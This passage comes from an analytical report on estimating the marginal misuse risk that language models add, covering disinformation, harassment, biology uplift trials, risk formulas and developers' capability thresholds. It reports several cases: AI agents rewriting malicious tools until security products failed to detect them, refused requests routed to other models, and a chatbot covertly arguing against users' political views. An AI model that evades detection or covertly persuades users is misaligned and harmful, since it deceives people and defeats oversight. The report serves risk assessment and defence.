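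Anthropic saw these attacks mostly at the preparation stage, so it has better evidence about the text than about the effect on victims. The clearest change is in scale. The Malaysian platform controlled more than 1,000 fake accounts. A harasser with that many could use a model to write a different message for each account, and the target could not filter out the messages by blocking a phrase.

### Defences that look for known items

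Online platforms have long used lists to detect known abusive images. Software turns a file into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. Neither kind can detect a newly generated image, because nobody has added it to the list.

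Fact-checkers similarly keep databases of claims they have checked and use software to find posts that repeat them. Word-for-word matching fails when a model rephrases a claim. Newer software compares meaning, so it could link a hundred versions of an old rumour about a bakery to one earlier check, but it would find no match for a new rumour. A text that uses true statements to support a false conclusion can also go undetected, since each statement would pass a check.

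The same weakness affects security software that looks for known malicious programs. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its tools. When a product recognised a tool, the agents rewrote the tool until it was no longer detected.

One replacement for a list is a classifier, which judges whether an item it has never seen is abusive or false. Classifiers trained on data from *ToxiGen* got better at detecting hate written by people. But classifiers make far more mistakes than lists do. Suppose that 1,000 of a million posts are abusive, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 900 abusive posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged posts would be abusive. Someone would have to review every flagged post, or the platform would delete thousands of harmless ones.

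A model with a search tool can look for evidence about a new claim immediately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared their automatic fact-checker's ratings with those of professionals and found a correlation of 0.84. Searching works best when reliable sources have already covered the subject. A search about customers poisoned by a bakery might find nothing, but that wouldn't prove the story is false.

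Investigators can also ignore the text and study how accounts behave. Anthropic says that coordination among the fake news sites was evident on 11 September 2025, when they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. The agency had also registered the sites within ten weeks and hosted them together. An operator can easily use a model to vary wording, but varying addresses, accounts and timing takes more effort. This method works against networks but is much less useful against one person who sends one invented story.

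Developers can act even earlier by training a model to refuse or to keep to the truth, as GPT-5.2 did. But small open models can also be persuasive, and their users can remove such safeguards.

### Whether supply or demand limits the harm

Some researchers think the supply of false stories hardly matters. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce before language models, and that most people see very little of it. Most of it is consumed by a small, very active group who seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. These people can already find what they want, and more false stories would compete for the same limited attention.

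Simon, Altay and Mercier make a similar argument about quality. Someone who wants a more convincing fake could already use Photoshop, and models also help honest journalists. Because reliable news is much more common than misinformation, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance towards misinformation. On personalisation, they argue that reaching people costs more than writing to them, and that targeted political messages have small effects.

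Later evidence mostly supports them. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than change them.

The most direct test is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive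 conversation about the same policy.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote, the hidden persuasion would shift about 1% of voters and the open conversation about 21%, though the 1% estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

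The chatbot rarely had an opening. It raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. To estimate the effect on users whom the message did reach, the team divided the overall effect by the extra share of users reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity is not the whole explanation. A passing mention was a weaker argument than a full discussion. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

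The experiment is strong evidence about a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains a model specifically to persuade, and it did not test propagandists who post on social media. The participants also knew they were in a study.

The reply to the sceptics is stronger on cost than on personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that information about the user produced a gain of 0.4 points, which fits the sceptics' view. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with about $100 with human persuaders. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey, and only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw their advertisement on Meta's platforms talked to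 it at all.

Being able to write more with less effort helps more when someone already has an audience. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed site that published much more after adopting AI tools, while its articles remained as credible and persuasive as before. In the Russian state-media cases, Anthropic found that Claude let one employee produce far more than they could have alone.

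The 2026 cases have also begun to fill two gaps that Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged in their argument. First, their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with many competing news sources, but the Central African operation broadcast by radio in one of the world's poorest countries, and the Bangladeshi one aimed its videos at rural viewers with limited literacy. Second, in 2023 they set aside as entirely speculative the possibility that chatbots would pose as real people, form relationships and then spread falsehoods. The operators who impersonated the Iranian activist did much the same, though with existing relationships and on a small scale.

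The argument from demand doesn't apply to harassment. A false news story needs readers who choose to look at it, but a harasser can send abuse directly to a victim who doesn't want it. A libel can also do damage with only a few readers, if they are the victim's employer, neighbours or customers. In these cases the work of writing limits the harm, and a model removes that limit, which is one reason to count attempts separately when calculating risk.

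## Calculating the risk a model adds

A language model can increase harm in four ways. It can lead more people to attempt harm, let each person try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or make each success more damaging. Most of these increases don't require new content, so judging whether a model's content is new can't replace estimating the risk it adds.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

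In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) and apply them to two threats. An assessor first describes the threat, including who would carry it out, then establishes how much risk exists without the model and what defences people already have. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

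| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexualised images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
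| Existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove known images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Users can adapt a model to one person's face, and it takes little skill |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can restrict the images |
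| Assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and use them | Misuse will continue on sites that don't moderate |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The verdicts differ partly because a company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, while the victim of a fake image gains nothing from having the software used to make it.

The verdict on software also depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GPT-6 Astra has since found unknown flaws in widely used products. Astra isn't an open model, and defenders can use it too, but an assessor could no longer take that assumption for granted. Even careful estimates go out of date, and assessors can tell more easily when to redo one if they have listed its assumptions.

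Few researchers complete all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not by themselves show an added risk, though their findings might still be correct. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that marginal risk had become a central concept in many analyses by August 2026. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

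The method starts from a threat that somebody has named, so it leaves out new threats that nobody has identified, which Kapoor and colleagues call "unknown unknowns". It also doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to release the model.

### A formula and a worked example

A simple formula separates the ways in which a model can add harm:

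expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

Actors are the people or groups who try to cause a particular harm in a given period, such as a year. Harm can be measured in any unit, such as money lost or people injured. The marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

Suppose that without the model, 1,000 people each make one attempt a year, each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, and each success does 100 units of harm. On average, one attempt a year succeeds, so the expected harm is 100 units a year. The table changes one factor at a time.

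| Effect of the model | Calculation | Expected harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Success is 1.42 times as likely | 1,000 × 1 × 0.00142 × 100 | 142 | 42 |
| Each person makes ten attempts | 1,000 × 10 × 0.001 × 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| One success in twenty is of a new kind that does 10,000 units of harm | 1,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 595 | 595 | 495 |

The 595 in the last row is the average harm per success, 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000. Only the increase in harm per success requires a discovery. A model could make success more likely by explaining a known method clearly, and could increase the number of attempts by writing messages quickly.

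The factor of 1.42 is the Boston laboratory trial's estimate of how much models helped novices with a typical task. Its interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the marginal risk in that row could be anywhere from −26 to 162. A real attack involves several tasks. If a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each of five successive tasks, the whole attack would become about 5.8 times as likely to succeed. If it helped with only one task, the factor would stay at 1.42, and if any task remained impossible, the model would add no risk.

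The formula multiplies its factors, so increases that occur together add more risk than the sum of the separate rows. With all three changes, the expected harm is about 8,450. The separate marginal risks add up to only 1,437, so an assessor who relied on that sum would miss most of the increase.

Rare discoveries can matter too. If only one success in a thousand were of the new kind, the expected harm would rise from 100 to about 110. If the new kind did a million units of harm, the expected harm would rise to about 1,100. An assessor therefore can't ignore new threats just because models seldom produce them, but the result then depends on how often models produce them and how much harm they would do, and nobody can estimate either well.

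An increase in one factor can also reduce another. Ten times as many false stories may compete for the same readers, which would lower the harm per story. Defences can also offset an increase in attempts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. If a model led to ten times as many fraudulent emails, but a filter that had stopped none before now stopped nine in ten, the same number would get through as before.

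Finding the numbers is the hard part for real threats. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to estimate the figures for a world without language models from the historical frequency of similar events, case studies and expert review. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for attacks ranging from phishing to espionage, comparing a world where attackers make no significant use of AI with one where every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. The difference is the risk from AI as a whole, so it can't be assigned to any one model.

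### "It is already on the internet"

People often argue that a model adds no risk if its output is already public. In January 2024, for example, a US national commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet (quoted in Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024).

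The argument holds if the same people could get the same result from the internet with the same effort and reliability. Someone who wants a basic meringue recipe can use the first search result, so a model that prints a similar one changes nothing. The same is true of a harmful fact that anyone can look up on Wikipedia. In both cases, all four factors in the formula stay the same.

The argument fails when the material is hard to find, as it was for the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who did far better with models than with the internet alone.

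It also fails when someone has to assemble the material from many places. Suppose a method depends on ten public facts, and a beginner has an 80% chance of finding and understanding each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model raises each chance to 95%, the chance of getting all ten rises to about 60%. The beginner is then more than five times as likely to have the whole method, even though every fact was already public.

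The argument's third weakness is that it treats instructions as something a person reads once. A beginner whose meringue collapses needs to know why. A web page can list common causes, but a beginner using a model can answer questions about what happened and get suggestions on what to change. It is less certain how much this adds in practice, since many of the novices in Boston made little use of the models to diagnose problems.

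Scale is the other exception, and sexualised images are the clearest example. People had made such images with Photoshop for many years, so the kind of threat was not new, but Photoshop takes skill and time. Kapoor and colleagues cite a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier machine-learning tools. Open models then made it easier for non-experts to target a particular person. An assessor using the argument from public availability would have calculated a marginal risk of zero for one of the clearest harms in the study.

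A model can help a user more or less than the internet does. For example, it may give a wrong answer where a good web page would have given a right one. The public availability of information therefore doesn't show whether a model provides extra help, which is a reason to measure uplift.

### The choice of baseline

The size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose the expected harm was 100 before language models existed, is 300 with the models now available, and would be 310 if a company released a new one. Compared with a world without language models, the marginal risk is 210. Compared with the models now available, it is 10. Both figures are correct, but a company that reported only the second would make the situation sound much safer.

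Most uplift trials use a baseline between these two, a person with internet access but no chatbot. This baseline works well for measuring what a model does for one user, but it is becoming artificial. Search engines now show AI summaries, which the Boston team had to block, and web pages increasingly contain model-written text.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that safety policies don't consistently specify which baseline applies.

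If a developer compares each release only with the last, a large total increase can go unnoticed. For example, a hypothetical company accepts any release that raises expected harm by less than 25%, and every release raises it by 20%.

| Release | Expected harm | Increase over the previous release | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
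| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |
| 10 | 619 | 20% | 519% |

Every release passes, but after ten the expected harm is more than six times its original level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, calls this "risk creep".

A company could pass such a test by dividing one large improvement into several small releases. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the problem grows with the number of companies. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month, enough to more than triple in a year. The post concedes that adding the increases this way overstates the total, because the companies' risks overlap and two systems that could each cause the same disaster don't make it twice as likely.

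A fixed baseline avoids risk creep but has drawbacks. An increase in risk since 2023 may have causes other than AI, such as cheaper equipment. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer while competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable, so total risk doesn't have to rise with each release.

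Developers can reply that they control only their own contribution. Anthropic (2026) changed its safety policy in February along these lines. The earlier policy had committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the overall risk is what matters to society, and that it depends on several developers. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the overall risk might hardly fall.

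For misuse, this reply is sound only under three conditions, which Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*: would-be attackers must know about the other, less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Switching is sometimes easy, as when the platform in one of Anthropic's biology cases sent refused requests to other companies' models. The other two conditions are more doubtful, since some attackers may know only the most famous chatbot, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than alone.

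Even when the conditions hold, each company's contribution can be close to zero while the total is large. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four was enough to cause the cancer. Some courts would hold every operator liable anyway.

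The reply therefore gives governments or groups of companies a reason to manage the total, but it is a poor reason to stop measuring it. A developer can report both the increase over existing models, which shows what its own decision changes, and the increase since a fixed date, which shows whether the overall risk is still tolerable. GovAI, the research organisation that published the analysis by Williams and colleagues, had a mixed reaction to Anthropic's change. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

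Comparing an open model with a baseline at release can't establish how much risk it will add, because users can later adapt the model and combine it with new tools. Users can also keep their copies, so the developer can't withdraw the model if the first estimate proves too low.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Different kinds of evidence help to estimate different parts of the formula. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, divide the evidence about a particular misuse into three stages:

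| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the model do this at all? | Red teaming |
| Performance | How well does it do it? | Knowledge tests, uplift trials, estimates of cost |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Monitoring by developers, journalism, records of incidents |

At the plausibility stage, a single success is enough for a positive result. Near misses can count too, because better prompts, better tools or further training may bring out an ability that testers narrowly failed to find. A positive result shows only that the chance of success is above zero.

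Performance includes reliability, cost and ease of use as well as quality. Suppose a model writes usable propaganda in one draft out of ten. A propagandist would have to read ten drafts, on average, to get one post, and might be better off hiring a writer. If nine drafts out of ten were usable, the model could multiply the number of posts the propagandist puts out.

Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators replied to the model's letters only slightly less often. A campaign could therefore use a model to fake public concern with little loss of credibility. The experiment doesn't show that anyone was doing so.

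Observed use fills that gap by showing who misuses a model, for what, and how often. Anthropic's reports of influence operations and sensitive biology projects are evidence of this third kind. Predictions about misuse can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

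The evidence from real use has weaknesses too. Skilled attackers hide, so the cases that investigators find may differ from those they miss. Few people misused early models for difficult tasks, but that is weak evidence about a later model that can do those tasks well. For a catastrophic harm, an assessor can't wait for the first observed case. The stages are therefore most useful for checking what a particular study has established. An assessor can't use red teaming alone to estimate how many people will attempt misuse, or a clean record of use to estimate what a determined person could achieve.

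### A sceptical review and the later trials

Peppin and colleagues applied similar standards to biology in December 2024 and concluded that the available evidence didn't support popular fears. Some of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, but the review's criticisms of the research were specific and easy to check.

In an influential 2023 study that later drew criticism, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The study concluded that language models would make dangerous biological agents widely accessible, but it had no group using only the internet, so it couldn't show that the chatbots had added anything. The 2024 trials by Mouton and colleagues and by OpenAI included internet-only groups, and neither found a statistically significant uplift from using a model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but didn't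 give full details of its method.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that getting information is only an early step in a chain. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and then has to make the agent and release it. At the time, they knew of no experiment that linked help with information to success at the later steps. They recommended studying the whole chain, with proper control groups, and said that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible.

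Later trials changed some of these points more than others:

| Point in the 2024 review | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Models give no significant uplift in finding information and planning | Out of date. Novices with models did several times better on computer-based biology problems. |
| No experiment connects information to laboratory work | Partly filled. The Boston trial found no clear benefit in the central tasks but couldn't rule out a doubling. |
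| Laboratory skill remains a barrier | Still supported. More than nine in ten novices failed the central tasks, with or without models. |
| Attention should shift from general models to specialised biology models | Weaker. Claude Mythos 5.1, a general model, outperformed a simple use of specialised software in one test. |
| Assessors should study the whole chain | Unchanged. No trial has covered an entire attack, and none could do so safely. |

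In their review, Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That number also looks less certain, because about one in fifteen of the Boston novices who had only the internet completed the central tasks. This doesn't show that they could carry out an attack, but if so many beginners can learn this much without a model, access to a laboratory and materials may limit the number of capable people more than skill does.

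The review's conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but citing it as evidence about the models of 2026 would be a mistake, because nobody had tested most of their relevant abilities when the review appeared.

### What to ask, and in what order

An assessor can take the five main questions in this order:

1. **Novelty.** Has anyone documented this way of causing harm? For a known threat, past incidents can supply a baseline. For a new one, there is no such record, and existing defences may not work. Either way, the assessment continues.
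2. **Correctness.** Would it work? If a set of instructions certainly fails, the assessor can usually stop. If nobody can test it safely, the assessor should carry forward a probability. For false stories and abuse, the question is instead whether people would believe the story or the target would be hurt.
3. **Access.** Who could do this with the model but not without it? The answer has to account for the time people spend searching, their ability to assemble the pieces and their need for help when something fails. It gives the change in the number of actors and in their chance of success.
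4. **Scale.** How many more attempts would the model make possible, and could defences keep up with them?
5. **Severity.** How much harm would each success do, and is there a small chance of something far worse?

Asking the questions in this order saves effort because the later ones are harder to answer. If the harm could be catastrophic, however, the assessor should roughly estimate its severity at the start, since even a small chance that the method works may justify a full investigation.

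A campaign of invented complaints about a bakery is a known threat, and the complaints don't have to be true to do harm. A model hardly changes who can run one, since anyone who can write could already make up a complaint. But one person with a model could post a thousand different complaints in an afternoon, and the bakery could lose most of its customers. Nearly all the added risk comes from scale, so an assessor who stopped after finding that the threat wasn't new would miss it.

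## How safety frameworks separate known from new threats

Reliable numbers for such a calculation are scarce, so the leading AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds* to decide which safeguards a model needs. A threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons.

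### From ability to safeguards

A developer first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a known weapon. It then tests each new model for signs of that ability, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and applies the safeguards it promised for that level. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

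The decision is the hardest step, because the evidence is seldom clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's 2025 trial of plans to acquire a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was about 2.5, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set, and all the participants made mistakes that would have made their plans fail. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

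In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its decisions to tests chosen in advance and began to require an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic now describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests but the results can't show whether the risk is low or high.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons

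Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and use it. The weapon doesn't have to be new. CB-1 therefore concerns who can get such a weapon and how much damage it could do.

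A model reaches the CB-2 threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist in developing a new weapon. According to the policy, there may be only a few hundred such specialists. The threshold concerns a team that lacks one but has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. With the model's help, this team would have to be able to do everything from designing the weapon to releasing it.

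For models at CB-1, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous conversations, checks on users who need exemptions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. For models at CB-2, it promises to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of requests, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a new weapon. It also recommends that the whole industry secure such models even against well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to achieve this alone.

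### The May 2026 revision of CB-2

Anthropic has revised its threshold for new weapons more than once. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In February 2026, it replaced this with one that also covered smaller teams, and it reworded the new threshold on 26 May.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
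| What the model has to do | Significantly help | Replace scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist |
| Damage the weapon could do | Far more than COVID-19 | As much as COVID-19, or more |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Replacing a leading specialist is much more demanding than giving significant help, so this change made CB-2 harder to reach. Lowering the required damage made it easier to reach, because a weapon only as bad as COVID-19 now counts. The fixed comparison with 2023 also makes it easier to reach over time, since help from newer models can't become part of the baseline.

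Anthropic called the revision a clarification. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that its arguments for why earlier models fell short of the threshold would work under either wording. That is plausible for those models, but less so for Claude Mythos 5, which came out after the change. The old threshold required both significant help and a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could give well-resourced attackers significant help if it had no safeguards. The model might still have fallen short of the old threshold, but Anthropic would have had to argue this from the severity of the weapon rather than the limits of the help.

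Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the main scenario is a model replacing experts but worries about considering only that scenario. For example, a model might instead make ten ordinary biologists so much faster that they succeed without a leading specialist's judgement.

### The ratings in Anthropic's risk reports

A threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's risk ratings also account for its safeguards and how likely anyone is to attempt an attack. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

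New weapons got the higher rating partly because Anthropic had fewer safeguards against them, even though it believed its models could not yet help much with them. Its best models were already under CB-1 protections, including filters against help with known weapons. It had no filters aimed at the full range of work on new weapons, so its case for low risk depended on the limited ability of Claude Opus 4.6. It hesitated to extend the filters because they would also block useful medical and biological research. The higher rating also reflected the greater damage a new weapon could do.

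In August, Anthropic raised the rating for known weapons to "low" because it had found a failure in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters had not covered the platforms where contractors rate and test models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges there without the filters. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations.

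Anthropic then had a model search the transcripts, which marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but said it made other undiscovered gaps more likely. It also corrected its February rating because the filters were already off when it published the February report.

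The rating for new weapons stayed at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, notes that none of the ratings that rose went higher than that. According to Mowshowitz, the August report supports this rating with a chain of rough estimates. It gives each hostile group or state a 1% to 10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Taking the highest figure at each step gives:

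0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The lowest figures give 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits these numbers if there are about ten such groups or states.

Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low. Anthropic cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, so some states may already have taken the first step. The chance of success should also depend on how much a model helps, which is what the assessment is about. And a weapon can escape by accident, as dangerous microbes have escaped from laboratories.

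Even on Anthropic's own figures, a "low" risk carries a large expected loss. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. COVID-19 cost the world about $14 trillion in lost output, by one estimate that Anthropic cites, so an equally damaging weapon would mean an expected loss of about $28 billion a year. That figure covers the whole threat, of which Anthropic's models add only a part.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

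OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. In general, a model at the High level significantly increases an existing kind of severe risk, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind with "no ready precedent".

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create *known* threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, comparable to the most dangerous class of biological agents on an official US list. It is also Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human help. This second criterion includes known agents that the law already restricts, so a model could be Critical without creating a new threat.

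OpenAI makes a similar distinction in cybersecurity. It rates a model's capability as High if the model can automate familiar attacks so that someone can carry out many more of them, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical need them during development. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI was mainly concerned with the High level for biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that models were not yet creating completely unknown biological threats, and that he worried more about people reproducing what experts already knew. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also testing for help with new biological threats.

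All this wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI said then that it had no Critical models and expected to revise the framework before it had one. The AI Security Institute notes in its report on its hardest simulated network that OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so newer wording may apply.

The framework uses "new" in a second sense. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that are "net new", meaning people could not have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and who causes it, so if a model allowed a novice to build a weapon that only governments had built before, the danger would be net new even though the weapon was decades old. This definition avoids the mistake of treating anything already documented as harmless.

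### Novelty, access and severity compared

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* bases its weapons threshold on whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It has no separate threshold for new weapons.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who follow it have to assess whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or significantly increases the damage an attacker could do, whether the method is new or already known.

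| Threshold or rule for weapons | Does novelty count? | Whose access counts? | Does severity count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | No | People with basic technical training | Yes |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Yes | Well-resourced teams without a leading specialist | Yes, at the level of COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | No | People with basic relevant training | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes, unless the model can do all the work itself | Experts, or anyone if the model does all the work | Yes |
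| Google DeepMind | No | People with low to medium resources | Yes |
| EU code | No | Malicious people in general | Yes |

Every row includes access and severity, but only two include novelty. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger under any of these frameworks just by showing that the information is already public. Where novelty counts, it usually marks a more serious threat from more capable attackers.

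### The argument that high thresholds favour "not crossed"

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, criticised thresholds that describe the end of a long process. To show that a model has reached CB-2, an evaluator needs evidence that it could help a team through the entire development of a new weapon, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so some uncertainty always remains. The post argues that this pushes developers towards concluding "not crossed" even when they act in good faith.

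A yes-or-no verdict can hide a substantial risk. Suppose that a new weapon takes six steps to develop, and that the evidence gives an independent 85% chance that a model could replace a specialist at each one. The chance that it could do so at all six is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. An evaluator could honestly report that the model had probably not reached the threshold, but a 38% chance that it had would still be alarming.

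Evaluators can reasonably count missing steps, because one missing step can stop a weapon. But they may mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of ability, or forget that attackers can do some of the work themselves. Anthropic's CB-2 assumes a team of well-trained scientists, who might get past a step that the model handles badly.

The post proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 and adding warning levels between them. These would depend on measurements such as how much time a model saves in an uplift trial or how often people have to correct it. There could be separate levels for knowledge and for practical work. The developer would commit in advance to specific safeguards at each level and have to justify any decision not to add them.

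The post leaves the exact levels to experts, but existing tests suggest possible ones. Anthropic's exercises in generating ideas already estimate how long people without a model would need to reproduce the plans. If Anthropic had promised to extend its safeguards when that estimate reached ten working days, Mythos 5.2 would have triggered the extension and Opus 5.5 would not have. Stage 2 on Esvelt's scale, at which only an expert who already knows about a threat can get it from a model, could also serve as a level.

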